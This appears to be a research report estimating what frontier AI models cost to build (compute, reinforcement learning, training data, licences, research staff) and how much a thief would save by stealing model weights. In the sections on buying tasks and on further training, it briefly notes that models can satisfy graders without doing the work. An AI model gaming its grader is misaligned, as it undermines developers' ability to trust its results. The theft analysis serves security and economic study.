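Epoch AI priced the 246 million hours in two ways. Rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gave a median of $490 million. Adding the hardware's depreciation to the cost of electricity also gave $490 million. For GPT-4, the rental estimate was about twice the ownership estimate, so renting had become cheaper relative to owning. The agreement between the two methods is not evidence that 246 million hours is correct, because both start from that number. Neither estimate includes the cost of experiments or of what xAI called a massive effort to collect training data with answers that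 can be checked.

If "pretraining scale" means that reinforcement learning used as much chip time as pretraining, each stage cost about $245 million. The reinforcement learning would have taken 123 million GPU-hours, or 26 days on all 200,000 GPUs of xAI's Colossus cluster.

Using as many operations for reinforcement learning as for pretraining would be much harder. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, its largest known training run. At the prices in the table, an equal split of these operations would cost $650 million for pretraining and $1.5 billion for reinforcement learning, even on the cheaper assumption. The reinforcement learning alone would have occupied the whole cluster for nearly five months.

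Epoch AI's own figures don't fit those assumptions well either. To do 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 246 million hours, the chips would have had to run at 57% of the peak speed that Denain and Wu use, or 37% of the peak they use for lower-precision arithmetic. The sixfold gain in training efficiency that xAI reported could explain part of this, if it came from keeping chips busier. Otherwise the number of operations is too high or the number of hours is too low. Equal chip time is easier to reconcile with $490 million, but the split is a guess.

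Statements at the launch were no more precise. R&D World reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, described a tenfold increase in training from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. But Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports the second increase as ten times as much reinforcement learning. If Grok 4's pretraining was as large as Grok 3's, and reinforcement learning grew from a tenth of that amount to an equal amount, total training grew only 1.8-fold, not tenfold.

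### Shares from 2024 to 2026

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that spending on reinforcement learning was still small at every company (quoted in Signal to Noise). SemiAnalysis said much the same in June, a month before Grok 4 came out.

Some developers report post-training relative to pretraining, while others report it as a share of all training. A stage that costs 10% as much as the training before it makes up 9% of the total. The table gives each figure in both forms.

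| Date | Model | Compared with earlier training | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | Typical language model | 1% | 1% |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | OpenAI's o-series | 1–30%, assumed | 1–23% |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | 3.6% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | about 100% | about 50% |
| Late 2025 | Olmo 3 | 10% | 9% |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10% | over 9% |
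| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | about 570% | 85% |

The range for the o-series is an assumption Epoch AI made when it broke down OpenAI's 2024 spending, not a figure OpenAI disclosed. One percentage couldn't describe the whole series, because reinforcement learning increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3, according to OpenAI, as cited by Khatri and colleagues. If o3 was at the top of the range, o1 was below 3%.

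R1-Zero's 3.75% comes from Khatri and colleagues, who call it a share of pretraining compute. It equals 100,000 GPU-hours divided by the 2.664 million that DeepSeek spent pretraining V3, so it measures chip time. The share of operations was probably nearer 1.6%. (R1's reinforcement learning was also cheap in dollars, as its stated cost of $294,000 shows.)

DeepSeek says its post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that means the cost of pretraining V3, whose design V3.2 largely shares, the budget was more than 266,000 GPU-hours, or $530,000 at $2 an hour. That is over fifty times what the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* reports for V3's post-training. DeepSeek also argued that open models were falling behind closed ones partly because their developers spent too little on post-training, which suggests it thought closed laboratories were spending a larger share.

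The newest figure comes from Cursor, which built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor says that 85% of the total compute went into its own additional training and reinforcement learning. The share for reinforcement learning alone is smaller, because the additional training includes more pretraining on code. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor trained the previous version, which started from the same Kimi weights.

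Reinforcement learning's share hasn't risen steadily. Five months after Grok 4, DeepSeek's share was far lower. A specialised programming model also isn't a good guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic spends on a general one. The evidence supports a large increase from 1% in early 2024, though the share varies widely between developers.

### Limits to the trend

At first, reinforcement learning could grow quickly because it was such a small part of training. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and post-training costs 1. Raising post-training tenfold increases the total from 101 to 110. Another tenfold rise brings it to 200, and a third to 1,100. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale this kind of training tenfold every four months. It concluded in September 2025 that they couldn't sustain that pace for much more than a year.

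GPT-5 faced constraints besides chips. OpenAI could have applied its new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have required more high-quality tasks, and that each test would have taken longer and used more computing. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models had been outperforming its own at programming. Epoch AI therefore thinks that OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and accepted a smaller final run. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline. OpenAI later said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest run ever, which fits that forecast.

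Returns also diminish within a single run. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

**Gain in score = largest possible gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)**

C is the computing used so far, M is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, twice M gives 67% of the possible gain and ten times M gives 91%. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-weight model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

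Different training recipes reached different performance ceilings. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% of problems solved to 61%. A developer who didn't know about this fix couldn't make up the difference by running the old recipe for longer, but a thief who copies the finished weights gets the benefit of the fix without knowing about it.

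Cheng and colleagues also fitted curves to reinforcement learning, but found that how well the curves predicted later results depended on the training problems and the subject of the test. Their other experiments bear on whether the training teaches a model anything new. After reinforcement learning, their models were usually more likely to solve a mathematics problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. The training had made some successful strategies more common and suppressed others. On a planning task that the base model almost never solved, training improved both measures. One model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt, and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

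Cursor reported no such trade-off for its own product, Composer 2. The model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout training. The results are compatible because Cursor trained a far larger model on realistic programming tasks, while Cheng and colleagues stopped after 200 steps.

The mathematics result means that a stolen base model may already be able to produce many of the finished model's answers. But it would need many attempts at each question, which would use extra computing power every time, and the thief would need a reliable way to pick out the correct answer.

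### Stealing a base model or a finished one

A thief who steals a finished model gets the results of both pretraining and post-training, while one who steals a base model still has to pay for post-training. On the equal-time reading, stealing Grok 4's base model would save $245 million of the final run's cost and leave the thief to pay the other $245 million.

Free base models change the comparison because a developer who can download one doesn't need to pay for pretraining. The next table assumes that a final run costs 100 units and that any free base model is as good as the owner's.

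| Post-training share | Saved by stealing the base, no free one available | Saved by stealing the finished model, no free base available | Saved by stealing the finished model, free base available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 85% | 15 | 100 | 85 |

When reinforcement learning's share is 1%, a free base model removes nearly all of the thief's saving on the final run. At 85%, it removes very little, because an honest developer who starts from the free model still has most of the work to do. Post-training experiments would add to the last column, since a free base model doesn't replace those either.

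The total in the table is fixed at 100 units, but post-training's share can also rise without any increase in post-training if pretraining shrinks. In Epoch AI's illustration of the methods behind GPT-5, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. The total falls by 89%, and post-training's share rises from 1% to 9%. If an equally good base model is available for free, stealing the finished model saves $2 million in both cases.

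Grok 4 is the opposite case. If xAI kept pretraining spending at $245 million and raised reinforcement learning spending from a tenth of that to the same amount, the total grew from about $270 million to $490 million. If a thief could have used a free base model of equal quality instead, the saving from theft would have grown from about $25 million to $245 million. The dollars spent on post-training are therefore a better starting point for estimating the saving than post-training's share of the total cost.

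However, a free base model is often weaker than the owner's. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, highlights a result from Khatri and colleagues in which a larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match an 8-billion-weight model. At that ratio, a developer with the weaker base would need 60 units of compute to match what the owner achieved with 10, and the model's maximum performance might be lower. Stealing the owner's base model would then be worthwhile even with a free one available.

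Cursor's Composer 2.5 shows how far an honest developer can get starting from an open base model. On Cursor's own benchmark it scored 63.2%, close to 64.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both run at higher than default settings. On the public Terminal-Bench test, it was level with Opus but 13 points behind GPT-5.5. The base, Kimi K2.5, came with conditions. Its developer, Moonshot, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used it through a hosting company under an authorised commercial partnership.

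Cursor then chose to stop relying on that base. In May 2026 it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times as much total compute. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI released the first model from their collaboration that July.

One base model can also support several finished models. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so all of these models share its pretraining cost. If a thief already had a copy of that base, stealing GPT-5 would save only the cost of the later post-training, including any experiments it still required.

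Post-training may be easier than pretraining to copy without stealing the weights. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models with reinforcement learning, then used their answers to train a general model. Models trained on those answers were only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. A rival could try the same with a free base model and answers bought from the owner's service, which would reduce the saving from theft. But an outsider would probably do worse, because DeepSeek had unrestricted access to the specialists and started from the same base model they did.

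Which file the thief steals also affects the cost of removing a watermark. Further training may erase the watermark at no extra cost if the thief has a base model, which needs that training anyway, but a finished model would need it only to remove the watermark, and the training could damage the model. When Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3, which had already been through post-training, on worked mathematics solutions, it got worse across the other subjects they tested.

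## The Anthropic copyright settlement and the price of training data

The cost estimates for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 leave out what their developers paid for data. The largest known payment connected with training data is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers. Anthropic had downloaded their books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The payment is about three times the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run, but it settled a claim about past copying, and developers pay quite different prices for data to train a new model.

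### What $1.5 billion paid for

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training a model on their books was fair use, which doesn't require permission under US copyright law. A trial was to decide whether Anthropic could lawfully take the books from pirate sites, but the two sides settled that August. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on 20 July, the settlement covers 482,460 works, and rightsholders had claimed 440,490 of them by April.

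The usual figure of $3,000 per work is approximate, and the exact price depends on what goes into the division.

| $1.5 billion divided among | Price for each |
|---|---|
| Works covered by the settlement | $3,109 |
| Works claimed by April 2026 | $3,405 |
| Claimed works, after lawyers' fees and administration | about $3,140 |
| All ebooks that Anthropic downloaded | about $214 |

The third row deducts $101.6 million in fees and about $15 million for administration. The fee figure comes from ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Martínez-Olguín approves historic Bartz v. Anthropic Class Action settlement* (2026). The row leaves out interest and smaller expenses. The last row uses the Authors Guild's count of roughly 7 million downloads. Most of those files fell outside the settlement, which covers only books with a standard identification number and a timely US copyright registration.

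The price reflects the risks of a trial more than the books' usefulness for training. US law allows damages of $200 to $150,000 per work, and the most common award is $750. Damages for 482,460 works would be $362 million at $750 each and $72 billion at the maximum. Anthropic would have owed nothing if it had won on fair use. The two sides also agreed on a flat rate, so the payment is the same for a short novel as for a long textbook. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a statement from one of the authors' law firms, says Anthropic would have paid another $3,000 for every work above 500,000.

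Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, rightsholders give up claims about the copying and use of the listed works up to 25 August 2025. They keep all claims about later conduct and about anything a model writes, so the payment did not buy Anthropic a licence. Anthropic must also destroy the downloaded files, so it can't train its next model on them.

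Anthropic stated as part of the settlement that the training data for its commercially released language models included nothing from the two pirated collections. If so, someone who steals a released Claude model gets nothing learned from those files, and the saving doesn't include the $1.5 billion. But this is the company's own statement, and it had the files before it released its first model. Hachette's *Anthropic Settlement Claims Process FAQs* dates the downloads to between July 2021 and August 2022.

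Even if the statement were wrong, a rival who wanted the same books could buy them. At an assumed $20 each, one copy of each of the 482,460 works would cost less than $10 million, not including scanning. The June 2025 ruling would allow training on those copies, although other courts may disagree with it.

Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) noted that opponents of the settlement had filed several appeals. Both sides have since told the court that they consider the settlement in effect unless a late appeal goes forward. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, gave 15 November 2026 as the latest expected date for the first payments to rightsholders.

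### Licences for forums, news and books

A licensing deal is closer to a true price for data, because the buyer gets the right to use it. Few companies publish the amounts. Reddit did so in February 2024 because it was about to go public, but most other figures come from journalists.

| Seller and buyer | Amount | Term | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and several buyers (2024) | $203 million in total | 2–3 years | Company filing |
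| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | More than $250 million | 5 years | Press report |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft (2024) | $5,000 per book | 3 years | Press reports |
| The New York Times and Amazon (2025) | $20–25 million a year | Several years | Press report |

The two news deals also let the buyer show articles or summaries to its users, and News Corp received part of its payment as credits for OpenAI's services. The training rights alone must therefore have cost less than the amounts in the table.

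The HarperCollins licensing deal is the best comparison with the settlement because both set a price per book. Microsoft paid $5,000 per book for three years of use, split between the publisher and the author. Anthropic paid about $3,100 per book and is not allowed to use the books again. Licensing all 482,460 works at HarperCollins's price would cost $2.4 billion, but that offer covered only some non-fiction titles, and no developer is known to have licensed half a million books that way.

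A developer that paid for all of Reddit's contracts and both news deals would spend at most about $180 million a year. A thief avoids this cost only if an honest developer would have needed the licences to get an equally good model. Many developers have trained good models without them, so the saving is probably much smaller.

### Cleaning and generating text

Most training text comes from the public web and costs almost nothing to obtain. Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly copies a large part of the web and gives the copies away. Developers extract the text from these pages, then remove spam, other poor material and duplicates. They typically find near-duplicates by comparing short numerical fingerprints computed from each document's word sequences.

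The computing for this work is cheap compared with training. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, spent about 6,000 H100-hours scoring the 15 trillion tokens of its FineWeb dataset for educational value, which costs $12,000 at $2 an hour. BLOOM's record lists 58 megawatt-hours for data processing, benchmarking and similar work, equal to 13% of the electricity used for the final run. If cost was proportional to electricity use, this work cost about $160,000. Companies that run their own crawlers pay more, but they don't publish the amount.

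Synthetic text costs more because a language model has to write it. A rough estimate of the computing is:

**Operations ≈ 2 × weights active per token × tokens written**

The multiplier is 2 instead of the 6 used for training, because the model only produces each token and doesn't learn from it. Suppose a model with 10 billion active weights writes 10 trillion tokens, the amount of synthetic text in K2-Horizon's pretraining data. This takes 2 × 10²³ operations, or 560,000 GPU-hours if the chips run at 10% of their peak speed, and costs about $1.1 million. A model with ten times as many active weights would cost ten times as much, and giving it source documents to rewrite would add to the cost.

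Ai2's records for Olmo 3 give a similar result. Generating synthetic data took about as much electricity as all of the project's final runs, which cost $3.0 million at rental prices. Development compute already includes the computing used to generate this data.

The people who design the filters cost more than the computing, but their pay belongs under staff.

### Prices for human-made data

Developers also pay people to make training data. Experts write sample answers, rate the model's answers and build tasks for reinforcement learning, each with a grader that checks the result. For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that sell such tasks what the tasks cost. Prices for recordings of people at work come from *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), 虎嗅网's account of the Chinese data market.

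| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Working copy of a simple website, for training agents | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Record of a user's actions in an app (China) | 1,000–3,000 yuan, or about $150–440 |
| Complete record of a work task (China) | about 10,000 yuan, or $1,500 |

Individual purchases cost little compared with a frontier model's computing bill. OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop its ChatGPT agent, according to SemiAnalysis. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million. An agent can practise hundreds of tasks on one copy, so the developer needs far fewer copies than tasks.

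Much of the price of a task goes toward checking it. A model may satisfy the grader without doing the work, and Barber and Denain's interviewees described many rounds of fixes to prevent this. Several buyers also wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task it never solves may be impossible.

Faulty tasks are common even in well-known collections. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, after checking 138 of the problems and finding serious faults in 59.4% of them. Chinese developers have started testing whether purchased data improves a model, and have blacklisted some suppliers. A buyer that discards half of the tasks it purchases pays twice the list price for each useful one.

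Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more for good tasks because training on bad ones wastes expensive computing. Its estimate is:

**Computing per task = tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts × times reused**

At 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, a task attempted 64 times in each of five uses takes $2,400 of computing over its life. Mechanize sells tasks, so it benefits if buyers accept this reasoning, and some of its assumptions are generous. Using 16 attempts, as Cheng and colleagues did in their experiments, would cut this to $600. Either way, the computing is a training cost, and only the task's purchase price belongs under data.

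A developer can save money by making its own tasks. DeepSeek used mostly automated methods to generate the 85,000 prompts that trained V3.2 to use tools. Buying that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost $17 million to $170 million. Purchased tasks may be better or harder, so DeepSeek may not have got the same thing for less, but a rival with similar skills wouldn't have to pay the full market price.

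### What laboratories spend on it

The revenues of data suppliers give a rough idea of total spending. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to produce training data and evaluate models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, according to 茄子's (2026) *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which summarises a press report based on a financial document. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts.

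Model developers therefore paid Mercor about $560 million in six months. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If five developers split all of that spending equally, each would pay Mercor about $220 million a year. The split is a guess, and some of the money went to evaluations instead of training data. But developers also buy from Mercor's competitors, such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing.

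Chinese developers appear to spend less. The six largest together pay US data-labelling firms about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), which cites Forbes. That is an average of about $83 million each, not counting any purchases from Chinese suppliers.

Estimates of Anthropic's spending on reinforcement learning environments, the software or simulated workplaces in which a model attempts its tasks, vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the next year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Wing expected laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into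 2026, which would still leave Anthropic below $500 million. An amount that executives discussed is weaker evidence than signed contracts, but Wing's figure covers only some suppliers and excludes the environments that Anthropic builds itself.

On this evidence, a leading laboratory probably spent a few hundred million dollars on human-made data in 2026. Computing still costs much more. OpenAI alone may spend about $25 billion on development compute this year.

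### The labour behind free text

Developers pay nothing to the authors of most of their training text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write it:

**Labour value = words ÷ (30 words a minute × 60) × $3.85 an hour**

Thirty words a minute is a slow typing speed, but it leaves no time for thought, research or editing. The wage is the median of the legal minimum wages in 167 countries. At this speed and wage, a 70,000-word novel takes 39 hours and costs $150. Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures so that their conclusion would hold under any reasonable change to them. Their formula values the text of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, whereas its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing.

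They applied the formula to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and found that the text was generally worth 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4. It was about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, mainly because V3 was so cheap to train. If each token counts as a word, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens are worth about $32 billion, which is 5,700 times the $5.6 million training cost DeepSeek published. But a token is usually shorter than a word. At three words to every four tokens, the value falls to $24 billion and the ratio to about 4,300.

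The formula's value per book is much lower than what rightsholders have received. Even if all 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement were 70,000-word novels, the formula would value them at $72 million, about a twentieth of what Anthropic paid. The totals for whole datasets reach billions of dollars because the formula also prices every forum post and product page.

Kandpal and Raffel use "replacement cost" to mean the cost of writing an equally useful dataset from scratch. But a developer who can't steal the weights can collect the same web pages that the model's owner collected, so the replacement cost of this text is the cost of crawling and cleaning it. The $24 billion measures work that people have already done and that neither the owner nor the thief paid for.

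They were arguing that developers should pay for training data. They acknowledge the objection that a programmer who learns from a blog post owes its author nothing, and the concern that compulsory payment would leave only the richest companies able to train models. Their results support that concern. Of ten organisations they examined, eight had trained on data worth more than a tenth of their annual revenue, and three of those eight on data worth more than a full year's revenue.

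If courts or lawmakers required payment at these rates, an honest developer's costs would rise by billions of dollars, so stealing a model would save much more. For developers who couldn't afford to pay, the saving from theft would depend on what the model was worth to them, as it does for a thief who can't get chips.

### The data bill a thief avoids

For a frontier model in 2026, the main saving on data is the cost of human-made answers, ratings and tasks. A year of purchases, which is a rough guide to the cost of a complete set, comes to about $80 million for a developer that spends like one of the large Chinese companies and perhaps $200 million to $500 million for one that has to match a leading American laboratory. Licences could add tens of millions of dollars if the developer needed them.

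This saving can be smaller than what the owner paid. Two founders of companies that build environments told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive sale. An owner pays extra to keep rivals from using the same tasks, but a rival who only wants a good model doesn't need exclusivity. If the owner spent $100 million on exclusive tasks, the rival might get similar ones for $20 million to $25 million.

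A thief who already buys data saves even less. American suppliers sell to Chinese as well as American developers, and the trade may grow. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and is seeking Chinese model developers as customers. A company that has bought similar tasks from the same suppliers, but lacks the chips to use them well, would save mostly on computing by stealing the weights.

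Stealing the weights saves the thief the cost of training data for that model only. A thief who wants to train a successor must still buy, build or steal the tasks, graders, ratings and cleaned text. Suppliers may be easier to steal from than the laboratory. According to 虎嗅网, Mercor, one such supplier, lost 4 terabytes of data in a breach, after which Meta suspended its work with the company.

The thief can use the stolen model to replace some of the missing data. Developers already train later models on an earlier model's successful attempts at tasks, and the stolen model can produce similar examples for the cost of running it. Generated data helps less with reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable grader for every task. The stolen model could help write graders, but people would still have to check them for loopholes.

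The owner also has to buy new data for the successor. A researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. By that rule, many of the tasks used to train the stolen model would be too easy for the next one. Licences also expire, and the HarperCollins deal lasted three years. The thief's disadvantage in training a successor is therefore smaller than the total the owner has spent on data. The thief mainly lacks the cleaned text, the graders that can be adapted to harder tasks, and the staff who know which data helped.

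## Meta's 2025 hiring and the cost of research staff

Data suppliers will sell to most developers that can pay, but people who know how to turn the data into a frontier model are harder to hire. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire many of them at once, and its offers gave outsiders rare evidence of what it costs to hire them.

### What Meta offered

Meta began hiring in June 2025 for a new team to create superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at every task. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang would lead the team. Wang had been chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and came to Meta as part of a $14.3 billion deal with Scale, according to Fortune (2025).

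The best-known figure from the hiring drive, $100 million, came from a competitor, OpenAI's head Sam Altman. He said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of that size, and more than that in yearly pay. Many publications repeated this as fact, so the technology writer Siegler checked the recording and found that Altman had described giant offers to "a lot of people".

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* quotes him as saying of the job market, "It's not that hot." Bosworth said that only a few leadership roles commanded a premium. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, he also said that some new hires had been offered $100 million in total pay, not as a signing bonus. Bort and Temkin (2025), in *Meta is offering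 multi-million pay for AI researchers*, reported that a researcher Meta had recruited also denied the signing bonuses.

Both executives had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman was trying to keep his staff, and Bosworth was talking to Meta employees who might have wanted the same money. Bosworth still conceded that a few people received offers of about $100 million.

| Amount | What it was for | Basis |
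|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | Altman's statement, disputed by Meta |
| $100 million | Total pay for some new hires | Press report of Bosworth's remarks to staff |
| $200 million over several years | Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on foundation models | Press report |
| Up to $300 million over four years | The largest offers to researchers | Press report |
| More than $1 billion | One researcher | Press report |
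| $14.3 billion | Deal with Scale AI that brought Wang to Meta | Press report |

The $300 million figure comes from *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. It works out to $75 million a year, more than the $63 million Apple paid its chief executive, Tim Cook, in 2024.

Meta paid less for skill than these packages suggest. Some of the money replaced shares that recruits gave up when they left their old employers. Recruits also have to stay to collect the full amount, and the researcher with the billion-dollar package left in September 2026 after one year. If that package was spread evenly over four years, Meta paid about a quarter of it.

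The Scale deal is even harder to treat as pay, because Meta also received 49% of the company. Hiring Wang cost Meta nothing extra if the stake was worth what Meta paid, but $1.4 billion if it was worth 10% less.

Competition between a few very rich companies also pushed up the offers. Bosworth said OpenAI was matching them, and companies competing this way pay partly to keep researchers away from their rivals. A thief choosing between stealing a model and building one doesn't have that motive, so Meta's top offers are a poor guide to the cost of a whole team.

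### Pay across a whole laboratory

Anthropic's accounts are more useful because they cover everyone it employs. The company spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). These figures imply a staff of about 5,300 and annual compensation of about $1.28 million per person.

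Revenue figures support the headcount. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that Anthropic's revenue over twelve months was $6.6 million per employee. Total revenue for that period was about $35 billion, which again gives about 5,300 employees.

An average of $1.28 million almost certainly includes a lot of stock, but may not include all the stock pay. Sacra, which tracks technology companies' finances, puts Anthropic's operating margin for the quarter at minus 3%, or an adjusted 15% excluding stock compensation and non-cash gifts to charity. The difference is about $3.1 billion. Unless at least $1.4 billion of that was gifts, the $1.7 billion leaves out some stock pay.

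OpenAI's figures give only an upper limit on what its researchers cost in 2025. Its research and development expenses that year, minus its payments to Microsoft, were $8.6 billion, and that money also had to cover data and any computing from other suppliers.

The staff cost of one model can be estimated as:

**Staff cost per release = research staff × monthly cost per person × months between releases**

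If a third to a half of Anthropic's employees develop models, their average cost matches the company's, and major releases are four months apart, the staff cost is $760 million to $1.1 billion per release. Four months is about the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The share of employees and the time between releases are assumptions, but the company's average cost is not. Researchers probably earn more than the average employee, which would raise the estimate, but some of them spend those months on later models, which would lower it.

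Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of OpenAI's spending in the four months before GPT-5 provides a rough check on the staff cost. Subtracting computing costs leaves about $2 billion for pay and data, and a staff cost near $1 billion fits within that.

Anthropic's average also changes the older staff estimates for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which assumed much lower pay.

| Staff for one year of development | At the pay first assumed | At Anthropic's 2026 average |
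|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 284 people at 20% of their time | $19 million | $73 million |
| DeepSeek-V3: 139 people, full time | $14–28 million | $178 million |

At the higher rate, a team the size of V3's would cost 32 times as much as V3's final training run. The thief's savings therefore depend more on where it can hire than on the price of chips. A company that can recruit good researchers in Hangzhou at local pay saves perhaps $20 million on staff by stealing a model like V3, while one that has to recruit them from Anthropic would save several times that.

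### What stolen weights replace

A thief who only wants to use the model doesn't have to hire people to repeat the research, but does need engineers who can spread a very large model over many chips and keep it running. Twenty such engineers at Anthropic's average would cost $26 million a year. That is much less than the staff cost of developing a frontier model, but more than staffing a project like V3 might cost in China.

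Further training requires people with different skills, who can choose the tasks, notice when the model is exploiting a grader, and decide when to stop. A thief who wants to build a successor model needs nearly the whole research team. Stealing the weights saves such a thief only the researchers' pay for the months it would have taken to reach the same point.

A rival laboratory already employs these researchers and would keep paying them after the theft. It gains only the other work they can now do, just as a thief who already owns chips gains only the chance to use them for something else. If the researchers would otherwise have spent four months catching up with the stolen model, four months of their pay is a reasonable estimate of the saving.

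Some thieves can't hire the right people at any price. Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, although his research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the departures felt like a burglary, according to CTech. If even Meta had trouble hiring, a criminal group or a government under sanctions would have much more trouble. For these thieves, as for those who can't get chips, the saving depends on what the model is worth to them.

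Hiring is also a slow substitute for theft. Recruits bring knowledge of what works, but not their old employer's weights, code or data, and they still need chips and time to train a model. Meta's reorganisation halted testing of Llama 4 Behemoth, and competitors then hired key employees away from Meta. High pay therefore doesn't guarantee a stable team, though these events don't prove that the hiring failed.

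xAI is a better example of a fast rise. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and two years later it released Grok 4. But xAI had also built its huge Colossus cluster, and its record can't separate the contribution of the staff from that of the chips.

### Agents that do research work

AI agents now do some of the work that researchers used to do, which could lower the labour cost of a new model. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, valued at the prices customers pay.

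A second OpenAI report, in November, put the median for October at $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This fourfold rise in about two months matches the monthly doubling reported in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had bills of $23,000 a day.

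The agents also succeeded more often:

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed between March and October.

So far, agents are an extra cost on top of pay. At $2,400 per researcher per day, they add about $550,000 a year over 230 working days. OpenAI's average pay may differ from Anthropic's, but if a researcher costs $1.28 million a year, agents raise the total by 43%. The labour cost of a given piece of research then falls only if each researcher gets more than 43% more done.

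A survey in the November report suggests that agents might lower the cost of research work. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, each gets 67% more done, and the cost of the work falls by about 14% with the agents counted at list price. This saving is small and rests on a hypothetical question. It would be larger at OpenAI's own cost of running the agents, which is presumably below the list price.

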